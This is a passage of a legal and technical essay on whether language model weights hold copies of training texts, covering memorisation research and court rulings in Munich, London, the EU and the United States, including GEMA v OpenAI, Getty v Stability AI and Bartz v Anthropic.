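The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* answers part of this criticism. Liu and colleagues compared the models' outputs with unrelated books and found an average coverage of 11%, against 49% for the books they tested after fine-tuning on a different author. This comparison accounts for stock phrases, but it can't show how many words the prompts supplied, because the prompts were not about the unrelated books.

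The new version also breaks the matches down by length. In the same tests, about 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of more than fifty, or just under 3% of the average book. A few books were very different. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, matches of more than fifty words covered 69% of the text in GPT-4o's output.

One of the paper's other experiments matters more to people who publish weights. Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, in its original form and in a version further trained as a chatbot. The original produced a matching passage of 2,680 words, and its coverage reached 92%. In the chatbot version, coverage fell to between 10% and 25%, but fine-tuning raised it to between 50% and 80%. These percentages have the weakness Cooper describes, but the changes are too large for stock phrases to explain.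 Chatbot training apparently leaves memorised text in the model but makes it harder to extract, and anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can memorise in total. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. To measure capacity, they used random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. As the amount of data grew, the amount memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With larger datasets, the models began to generalise and memorised less of each example.

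Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter from tests with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits for models that had to memorise random labels. Capacity evidently depends on what a model has to store and how long it trains, so a lawyer can't assume 3.6 bits per parameter for every model.

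Even if it were, we could infer little from it about a single book. At half a megabyte per novel, Llama 3.1 70B would have room for about 63,000 novels. That is far less text than its training data contained, but more than enough to hold any particular novel.

Average extraction rates have the same limitation. Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. That average would be the same if the model had memorised 0.6% of every book or all of one book in 167. The results for individual books are closer to the second case.

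Capacity is a more practical concern for scholars who publish an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for adapters on one small model, using random sequences, and treats this as a minimum. At that rate, an adapter with ten million parameters could hold 2.5 megabytes, or about five novels. If a scholar trained it on three novels, its small size would not prove that it contains none of them.

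### What makes models memorise

Repetition is the best-established cause. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls it the most widely corroborated finding in research on memorisation. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, the effect is more than proportional, so a passage with ten copies in the training data is more than ten times as likely to come out as a passage with one. The survey also cites an experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data without duplicates. (Removing duplicates is one of several ways to reduce memorisation.)

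*Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why so many copies are needed. The study followed individual passages through the training of the Pythia models. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly, and for passages that the models memorised through repetition, the adjustments from other texts often counteracted those from the passage itself. The models partly forgot these passages between copies, and only frequent repetition made up for the loss.

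This helps explain why famous books are most at risk. People quote them on websites, and pirated collections may contain several editions of them. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's coverage and its number of ratings on Goodreads. The seven largest models in the book study had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing quotations that are common online.

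Training on the same data several times also repeats every passage, even if the dataset has no duplicates. A large developer may use most of its data only once or a few times. A scholar who fine-tunes a model on twenty novels may train on them many times, so her model could memorise obscure books that a general model would not.

Larger models memorise more, and according to *FictionalQA* they need fewer repetitions to do so. In experiments with Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of passages from Pythia 1B, 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. But Llama 3.1 70B memorised far more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 65B, which is only slightly smaller. Meta trained both on Books3, so other training choices must account for much of the difference.

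### Where the measurements stop

The 0.1% cut-off is a scientific convention for avoiding false alarms, and the law sets no comparable threshold. A suffix that appears once in 1,000 tries may seem practically out of reach for a single user, but Cooper and colleagues point out that if a million people each entered the same prefix once, about 1,000 of them would get the exact suffix. How courts treat such figures depends on the rulings in each country.

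The result also depends on the prompt. Coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Where a test begins can also matter. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that models recalled repeated excerpts much better from the beginning than from random points further in. A researcher who samples a few pages from the middle of a book may therefore miss what the model has memorised.

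Most books have never been tested for recoverable text. The 200 books in the largest study are about 0.1% of Books3, which is only one part of the training data. The study's roughly 3,000 experiments took 394 days of computing time on a single graphics processor, or about three hours each. At that rate, testing one model on all of Books3 would take one processor about 72 years. That would hardly be practical for a university group, but a company with a thousand processors could finish in less than four weeks.

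## European and British rulings on whether weights contain works

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on whether a model's weights can be a copy of works in its training data. On 4 November the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. On 11 November Munich Regional Court I held that two OpenAI language models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. The two claimants had set out to prove different things, so the rulings are less contradictory than they look.

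### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the collecting society that later sued Suno, brought the Munich case over GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT. The songs included "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*. Models are most likely to memorise well-known text such as these lyrics.

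GEMA's evidence was that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word when users asked simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). A request for a song's lyrics supplies little more than its title, so the rest of the text had to come from elsewhere. GEMA argued that this was not a "double creation", the German term for two authors independently arriving at the same work. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, an analysis critical of the ruling, quotes the court's summary of the argument, which was that the matches came from training on the songs, not from a magical process.

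OpenAI answered that its models store no particular texts and reflect only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also relied on the text and data mining exception. According to the law firm CMS, it further argued that rightholders who put their works online had implicitly consented to this use.

The court sided with GEMA. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of the tokens in the memorised lyrics were very high, "often close to 100%". They have to be that high for a model to reproduce a whole song intact. If a model gives every token of a 200-token lyric a probability of 0.95, random sampling will produce the exact lyric about once in 28,500 attempts. At 0.99 it will do so about 13% of the time, and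 at 0.999 about 82%.

The judges considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. According to CMS, it was enough that the model could output them in recognisable form when prompted. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the judges treated the lyrics in the model and the lyrics in the chatbot's answer as two separate reproductions. A filter that stops a chatbot from displaying lyrics would therefore prevent the infringement in the answer but not the one in the model.

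The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed its claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. The injunction forbids OpenAI from storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A company that runs its own service could respond by moving its servers abroad, but this wouldn't help someone who publishes weights, because every user in Germany who downloads them stores another copy there.

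The case was pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich in September 2026.

### From lyrics to melodies

The same chamber applied its reasoning to music in *GEMA v Suno* on 31 July 2026, and made it easier for a rightholder to prove memorisation. The OpenAI ruling had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". According to Conventus Law, the court held in *Suno* that a model memorises a work if its parameters take over at least part of the content itself, and not only the patterns and correlations that a model normally learns. The copy need not be exact, and the test is which parts of the work the model has taken rather than how much. This fits *Infopaq*, under which copying even a short extract can infringe if the extract is original.

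GEMA had entered 338 prompts containing the lyrics, a style tag and the title of each song, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno said the lyrics had led the model to the tune. The court accepted that words constrain music to some extent, because a stressed syllable must fall on a stressed beat. But a composer could set the same words to an entirely different melody. Since the melody was not in the prompt, it must have come from the model.

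Suno also objected that GEMA had provoked the matches by repeating each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court replied that repetition does not steer a model, because the prompt, parameters and probabilities stay the same. Steering would require suggestive prompts that push the model towards a particular result. The court considered one matching output per song enough.

This answers the complaint about steering, but repeated attempts also make a chance match more likely. If an unrelated melody had a one-in-a-billion probability of matching, 176 attempts would raise it only to about one in 5.7 million. For a short, conventional hook with a one-in-1,000 probability, they would raise it to about 16%. The inference is sound only if the matching melody is long or unusual enough. The judges compared the songs note by note but refused to appoint an expert, because Suno had neither engaged with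 the research on memorisation nor offered another explanation. An appeal court might want expert evidence. One success in 176 attempts would still be a rate of about 0.6%, several times the 0.1% cut-off that Cooper and colleagues used for books.

The court compared the model to two compressed file formats, progressive JPEG and MP3. A progressive JPEG stores a picture in several passes, from coarse to fine, so the data for any one part are scattered through the file. An MP3 discards sounds that people would hardly notice. Scattered storage and missing detail do not stop either file from being a copy.

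Suno replied that a copy needs a stable state from which someone can retrieve the work repeatedly, whatever the context. The judges held that full access to the parameters meets this condition, and that the reproduction right does not require repeatable output anyway. Technical evidence supports the first holding, since the search that recovered the first *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B gives the same result every time. Ordinary users could not run such a search on Suno's model because Suno had not published its weights, but anyone can run one on an open-weight model.

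Conventus Law expected Suno to appeal, and to concentrate on the American training, the standard for memorisation and the 176 prompts.

### Why the mining exception did not cover the weights

Section 44b of the German Copyright Act implements Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive, the mining exception open to companies. According to Meese, the court in the OpenAI case accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover training the model itself. Memorised lyrics serve no further mining purpose and stay in the finished model. The court distinguished a 2024 Hamburg ruling about LAION, an organisation that assembled a dataset of images and captions, because that dispute concerned a dataset, not a model.

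Article 4 offers some support for this. It allows copies made for text and data mining to be kept only as long as the mining requires, whereas a novel contained in published weights stays there indefinitely.

The Suno judgment gives fuller reasons and sets a slightly different limit. The court held that section 44b applies to generative AI in principle. Legislators had wanted the exception to accommodate new technologies, and the German government had mentioned machine learning when it proposed the law. Analysing a text does not by itself infringe copyright, so the exception covers the copies that analysis requires, such as backups and conversions to another file format.

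Memorisation goes beyond analysis because the model incorporates the work as well as information about it. The directive does not require payment to authors for mining, on the assumption that mining does not affect their own exploitation of the work. The court thought this assumption failed once a model could reproduce the songs. It also refused to extend the exception by analogy to memorisation, since authors would then lose their protection without compensation. It placed the risk of memorisation on developers rather than authors.

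The court then went further, reasoning that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Even Phi 4 had memorised some famous quotations, so this reasoning, read literally, could exclude almost every large language model from an exception that the court had just held applicable to them. A narrower rule, under which developers may train but are liable for the works that a model actually memorises, would protect authors without contradicting that holding.

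Suno also did not meet the requirement of lawful access. It had downloaded the songs from YouTube by bypassing the "Rolling Cipher", a measure that prevents people from saving what they can freely play. The court held that permission to listen to the songs did not include permission to download them, so the exception would not have applied even if the model had memorised nothing. By the same reasoning, a scholar who removes the copy protection from e-books she has bought could lose the exception.

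Suno also could not rely on the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The court treated compliance with the Act as separate from compliance with copyright law, and noted that the official Code of Practice for such developers makes the same distinction.

*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, argues that the OpenAI judgment misunderstands machine learning, wrongly treats memorisation as reproduction and reaches the wrong policy conclusion. The technical criticism is hard to reconcile with experiments in which models produce pages of text that were not in the prompt. The legal criticism is stronger, but Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* reports that the prevailing view in German and international scholarship is that memorisation is reproduction.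 A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, argues that it falls outside the reproduction right.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a stock photo agency, sued the British company Stability AI in January 2023, claiming that it had infringed British copyright by copying Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It dropped the training claim and another about the model's outputs, which also ended its claim under database law, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

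The remaining claim was for secondary infringement. In British law, a person infringes by importing, possessing or dealing with an infringing copy if she knows, or has reason to believe, that it infringes. Getty relied on section 27's rule on imported articles, arguing that making Stable Diffusion's weights in Britain would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, first had to decide whether a model can be an "article". She held that it can, because the word includes intangible things (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). This helps rightholders, because if a model does contain a pirated novel, someone who downloads it into the country can be liable just as if they had imported pirated paperbacks.

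Getty lost on the meaning of "infringing copy". The judge held that an article must be, or contain, a copy in the sense of section 17, which defines copying. Getty had pointed out that Stability copied the photographs at the same time as it made the model, but the judge considered this insufficient. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* quotes the passage. If a student photocopies a whole novel without permission and writes an essay about it, the photocopy infringes copyright, but the essay doesn't become an infringing copy merely because she worked from the photocopy.

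An article can also stop being an infringing copy. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about chips that let PlayStation 2 consoles run copied games, the High Court held that a console's memory was an infringing copy only while it held data from the game. The Getty judge took a similar view of articles that no longer contain a copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her conclusion that the final weights of every version of Stable Diffusion "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". She called Getty's central argument, that the model was an infringing copy as soon as Stability made it, "entirely misconceived".

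As worded, section 27 depends on how an article was made. After this ruling it also depends on what the article contains, which brings British law closer to the American and German approaches.

The trade mark part of the judgment complicates the finding that the weights stored nothing. Getty also sued over its trade marks because Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with a Getty watermark. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, the judge found that the first versions did this frequently because of memorisation and overfitting, which means fitting the training data so closely that a model reproduces its peculiarities. She upheld the trade mark claim to a limited extent.

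The two findings are compatible because the same watermark appears on a vast number of Getty's pictures, so it occurred in the training data far more often than any one picture. But if the weights could hold the watermark, they could in principle also hold a picture that occurs often enough in the training data.

### The appeal in London

On 16 December 2025, Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary copyright infringement. Tobitt (2025), in the trade magazine Press Gazette, quotes her view that the question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general. She refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks. She also had the order record that Getty withdrew its main copyright claim late in the proceedings and that the court did not rule on it, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright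 infringement findings*. The ruling therefore sets no precedent on whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright.

The appeal was still pending in May 2026. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy of the work. If the Court of Appeal agrees, British law could become much stricter than the Munich rulings. A model trained abroad might then be an infringing copy in Britain even if nobody could extract a sentence or picture from it, because the court would look only at how the developer had made it. Tests showing that the model had not memorised any works would be no defence for someone who published its weights.

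### How far the two courts disagree

GEMA chose particular songs, showed that ChatGPT produced their lyrics, and argued that the weights must therefore contain them. Getty's surviving claim did not depend on the weights containing any particular photograph, so the London judge did not have to decide what follows when a model reproduces one picture almost exactly, as Stable Diffusion did with the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz.

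The judge's wording in *Getty Images v Stability AI* favours a narrow reading of the ruling. She asked whether the model was an infringing copy "taking the specific facts with which I am concerned". A novelist who could prove that a model had memorised her book might still win in an English court, because section 17 treats electronic storage as copying. Llama 3.1 70B and the first *Harry Potter* novel would test this much better than Stable Diffusion and Getty's library.

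The ruling can also be read more broadly, because the judge described the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training, and a developer could describe any model that way. Wyczik suggests that courts may be treating the technical form of the stored information as decisive. If so, the two courts disagree about the law, since the Munich judges considered the form irrelevant. However, the watermark finding counts against this reading, because a judge who thought weights could hold only general patterns would have had difficulty attributing the watermarks to memorisation.

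Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy in a model only when the work is easy to extract. (Lemley discloses that he used to represent the defendants in several AI copyright cases, including one against Stability AI, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.) That test would produce the same results as both rulings of November 2025, because simple questions were enough to get the lyrics and nobody had shown an easy way to extract Getty's photographs. It might not produce the result in the Suno case, where GEMA needed up to 176 attempts. On this point, the Munich court may be further from the approach Lemley and Cooper predict for the United States than it is from the London court.

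Proof of knowledge matters more in Britain than for a German injunction, which does not depend on fault. A university that publishes a model with no reason to suspect it contains a novel would not be liable for secondary infringement in Britain. If its researchers then test the model and find the novel, they have reason to believe that the weights are an infringing copy. Avoiding such tests would be poor protection, because outsiders can run them on any open-weight model and publish the results.

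### The Advocate General on training

*Like Company v Google* was the Court of Justice's first opportunity to rule on these questions for the whole EU, but its facts are unsuitable. In July 2023, a website owned by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. According to Rijo, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, none of which was in the article. The user's question had already mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake, so an answer that adds invented details to them is not evidence that the model contains the article.

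Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026 to treat the two questions about training as inadmissible. He cited the lack of evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, and pointed out that the press publishers' right covers only online uses of a publication, and training isn't one. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, had already called the link between the training question and the facts "spurious at best".

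Szpunar answered the questions anyway, to assist the Court. He warned that on hypothetical matters he would sometimes give only a provisional view, which he might refine in later cases.

He concluded that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he thinks Article 4 generally permits them. He also considered the three-step test, under which a copyright exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. He found that the test did not require a narrower reading of Article 4.

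The permission has two limits, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Developers must not take texts from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or circumvent technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. A website can declare an opt-out in robots.txt, its file of instructions for automated visitors. Szpunar thinks that even a clause in the terms of use may suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. He refers rightholders who want to check compliance to the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires.

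Szpunar's view mostly agrees with the Suno judgment. Both he and the Munich court apply the mining exception to generative AI in principle, and both deny it to developers who break through technical barriers. His view on lawful access would also be a problem for the Llama models, since Books3 was pirated. But his view conflicts with the Munich court's suggestion that unavoidable memorisation could exclude training from the exception altogether. If the exception generally permits training, it can hardly depend on the absence of memorisation, a condition large models rarely meet.

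### The trained model itself

Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" separately, within his analysis of reproduction. The Court's press release and KIberblick's summary describe his view of training but not his view of the model, which can't be inferred from it. The Munich court, for example, accepted that the text and data mining exception can cover copies made for training, but still found unlawful copies in the weights.

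Permission to train would not be enough for an open-weight release either, because Article 4 covers reproduction but not making a work available to the public.

If the judges follow Szpunar's advice on admissibility, their judgment in *Like Company* will not decide whether weights are copies, but other cases could raise the question again. *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (João Pedro Quintais, Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) lists two more references from Hungarian courts on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is also considering the mining exception in the LAION case.

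In both GEMA cases, the Munich judges saw no need to ask the Court of Justice about memorisation. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) reported this about the OpenAI ruling. Lower courts can generally choose whether to refer a question, but a court of last resort normally has to refer an unsettled question of EU law. If either GEMA case reaches the Federal Court of Justice, it would be much better suited than *Like Company* to a reference on memorisation, since a court has already found that specific works are in the weights.

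### What the scholars asked for

The European Copyright Society, a group of academics from several European countries, had asked the Court to be cautious because the case could have consequences far beyond one publisher's complaint. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* also called the Hungarian reference factually unclear. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, no interested party funds or instructs the Society, and its opinions represent the majority of its members. Szpunar wrote that the Hungarian court was "evidently lost in the AI landscape", and Quintais, who helped draft the Society's comment, notes that both the comment and Szpunar's opinion draw attention to the weakness of the reference.

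In their paper on the case, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), Bonadio, Guadamuz and colleagues acknowledge funding from Google, the defendant. This doesn't make their analysis wrong, but it is relevant to weighing Guadamuz's commentary on the case. After the hearing in March 2026, he called some of Szpunar's questions particularly problematic in TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. The opinion that followed keeps a clear distinction between training a model and using it to answer questions.

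Guadamuz writes in TechnoLlama that if training is lawful, a rightholder's next best argument is that the model is itself an infringing copy, so every release of it infringes too. He thinks this explains why memorisation has become so important in litigation, but that the argument treats models too much like storage devices. The Munich rulings avoid part of that objection because they concern the particular songs that GEMA proved were memorised and do not treat a model as a store of everything in its training data.

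The European Copyright Society's main worry was that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which multinationals from outside Europe offer AI as a service, without solving the problems of consent and fair payment for authors. A strict rule on weights would push Europe further in that direction, because large companies can buy licences that universities could seldom afford.

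## United States law on weights as copies and on fair use

An American developer can win a copyright case even if the court finds that the model's weights are a copy, because fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe. Perhaps for that reason, American judges have written much more about training than about the weights it produces. Anyone who publishes a model needs to know whether the training was fair use, whether the weights are a copy or a derivative work, and whether publishing them distributes copies to the public. Courts and commentators often treat these as one question, but a developer may break the law in training a model that retains nothing of a particular novel, or may train lawfully and produce a model that contains nearly all of it.

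### Two complaints about the model itself

Richard Kadrey and several other writers sued Meta in the Northern District of California in 2023 over the first Llama models. They argued that the models were themselves infringing derivative works because they "cannot function without the expressive information extracted" from the books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023), Judge Vince Chhabria called this argument "nonsensical" and saw no way to understand Llama as an adaptation of anyone's book.

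The writers also argued that everything Llama produced was an infringing derivative work. They gave no example, and said they didn't need one because Meta had copied their books in full during training. Chhabria held that they would have to show outputs that incorporated some part of the books. He dismissed both claims in November 2023 but let the writers amend them. Meta had not asked him to dismiss the claim about copying the books for training.

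Judge Chhabria was right to reject the plaintiffs' theory that a model is an adaptation of every book it was trained on. Under that theory, a model would be an adaptation of millions of books at once, including books from which it can't reproduce a sentence.

A group of artists made a better argument against Stability AI and three other companies over Stable Diffusion. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California dismissed most of their first complaint and told them to explain what they meant by saying that the model contained "compressed copies" of their pictures. They did so, and in August 2024 the court let the claims go ahead (*Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, 2024).

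The new complaint quoted Stability's chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. It cited research in which Stable Diffusion reproduced training images almost exactly. It also included pictures resembling the artists' work, which the defendants' products had generated when someone entered the artists' names.

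Orrick named two of the claims. The "model theory" is that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy or derivative work, and the "distribution theory" is that distributing the model amounts to distributing the artists' pictures. He noted that both depend on whether the model contains the pictures in some form, and said that a purely mathematical form did not defeat the claims at this stage.

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether they make a plausible case, so Orrick did not find that the model contains anyone's picture. The evidence was mixed. The chief executive's boast can't be literally true, since two gigabytes is only about three bits for each of the five billion images in the largest dataset. DeviantArt, one of the defendants, pointed out that the researchers had found only 109 near-copies among 350,000 heavily duplicated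 training images, or about one in 3,200. The artists did not claim that Stable Diffusion could produce an identical copy of any of their pictures.

Orrick distinguished Chhabria's order in *Kadrey* partly because it concerned a text model. That is a weak reason, because language models memorise too. The different pleadings explain the results better. The writers alleged that Llama depended on their books, while the artists alleged that Stable Diffusion still contained their pictures and could reproduce them. The artists also claimed that the model was itself a copy, a claim that doesn't require any adaptation. Chhabria's order therefore doesn't rule out a claim by a novelist who can show that a model reproduces her book.

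### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, agreed that the two orders were different. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training Report*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, explains that weights involve the reproduction right or the derivative work right if the model has retained or memorised "substantial protectable expression" from the work.

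The Office reasons much as Cooper and Grimmelmann do, and adds that weights are stable enough to count as fixed because they don't change unless someone trains the model further. It concludes that there is "a strong argument" that anyone who copies the weights of a model that has memorised works also copies those works.

Memorisation alone does not meet this test. The Office mentions an experiment with Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". When researchers gave Llama 3 the first word, it assigned a probability of 20% to "green" and more than 90% to each later word, so it would complete the sentence more than 14 times in 100. The model has clearly memorised the sentence, but American copyright does not normally protect a phrase this short.

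The Copyright Office's report says that later copying of the weights by people who did not train the model could also be prima facie infringement. DeviantArt had not trained Stable Diffusion but built an existing version into its own product, and Judge Orrick let the copyright claim against it proceed. A university that hosts a mirror of someone else's model would face the same argument.

Developers disputed all this in their comments to the Office. Google said that a model contains no copy of the training data, and OpenAI called memorisation rare and "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited a study that found a memorisation rate of about 1%. The Office replied that even 1% may not be trivial, since the study's dataset had more than 200 million documents.

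Courts do not have to follow the Copyright Office's report. Because the Office relies heavily on Cooper and Grimmelmann's article, the report is not independent support for their position. It is still the fullest official American statement on the subject, and it rightly distinguishes between models.

### Publishing weights as distribution

American courts apply the distribution right to downloads, even though the person who uploads a file keeps it and each downloader makes a new copy. They disagree about whether offering a copy counts as distribution. In *Hotaling v. Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1997), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that a library distributes a work when it lists it in its catalogue and makes it available to readers. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that distribution requires actual dissemination of a copy.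 The difference hardly matters for a popular model. According to the Copyright Office, people downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in one month. It could matter for a scholar's model that nobody has downloaded, although uploading the model would still have put a new copy on the repository's server.

When a company keeps its model on its own servers, users receive only the output. In his October 2023 order, Orrick found no plausible facts suggesting that DeviantArt distributed Stable Diffusion to people who used it through an app or website. The same weights could therefore support a distribution claim against a laboratory that posts them but not against a company that runs them as a service.

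The artists also claimed that Stability had falsely asserted copyright in their pictures by publishing its models under the MIT License, a common open-source licence. Orrick dismissed this claim permanently because the licence asserts rights in Stable Diffusion, and he thought no reader would take it as a claim to the training images. Publishers of weights can therefore attach an ordinary licence with little risk of this particular claim, but the licence gives downloaders no rights in any memorised text.

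### Two rulings on training in June 2025

Two judges in the Northern District of California ruled within two days of each other that training a language model on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated ones. Judge William Alsup held that the training and the scanning were fair use, but that keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen writers.

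| | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 23 June 2025 | *Kadrey v. Meta*, 25 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Favours the developer: training is highly transformative | Favours the developer: training is highly transformative |
| Nature of the work | Favours the authors: the books are expressive | Favours the authors, but counts for little |
| Amount taken | Favours the developer: copying whole books was reasonable for training | Favours the developer: copying whole books was reasonable for training |
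| Effect on the market | Favours the developer: new competing works are not a harm that copyright prevents | Favours the developer, because the writers had almost no evidence of harm |
| Evidence of reproduced text | The authors did not claim that any reached users | At most about 50 words from any of the writers' books |

The judges disagreed most about market harm. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* complained that Claude would produce a flood of books competing with theirs. Alsup answered that they might as well complain about schools teaching children to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because a pupil can't produce countless books in a fraction of the time. He considered this kind of harm, called market dilution, potentially the strongest argument against training on books without permission. He stressed that Meta had won because the writers suing it made the wrong arguments,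 and that his ruling bound only those thirteen writers.

Alsup came closer to the question of weights, accepting for the sake of argument that Claude's models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books. This did not change the result, because Anthropic used software to stop infringing text from reaching users, and the authors did not allege that any had reached them. He wrote that the authors would have had a different case if the outputs had infringed. The later extraction of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that such software doesn't stop everything.

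In *Kadrey*, the experts tried prompts designed to make Llama reproduce its training data. No prompt produced more than about 50 words from any of the writers' books, which Chhabria considered too little to affect sales. This result fits the later measurements of *Sandman Slim*, but it is weak evidence about famous books such as *Harry Potter*, whose author was not a plaintiff.

Neither ruling decided whether a developer may publish weights that contain protected text. Anthropic had not published its models. Meta had published Llama, but the writers did not revive their claim that Llama was itself an infringing work after Chhabria dismissed it in 2023. By 2025 their case was about the copies Meta made to train Llama and a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims in *Bartz*,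 so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's reasoning.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the first appeals ruling on training and fair use went against the developer, Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross wanted to build a competing search engine. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments that answered it well or badly. The contractor used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and Ross converted the memos into training data.

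In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defence (Bibas, 2025), having changed his mind since his 2023 ruling in the case. Ross had argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which it had turned into "numerical data". The law firm FKKS explains that Ross relied on earlier rulings that allowed intermediate copying, in which a company makes copies while developing a product but does not sell them. Bibas distinguished those rulings, and he did not consider the use transformative because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw.

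The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly.

The ruling shows that a developer can lose on fair use even if its product never displays a protected sentence. Ross's system returned only passages from judgments, which are free of copyright. But the ruling has limited relevance to weights. Thomson Reuters complained about headnotes copied into the memos, so the judges did not have to decide whether the trained system contained the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves also pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative.

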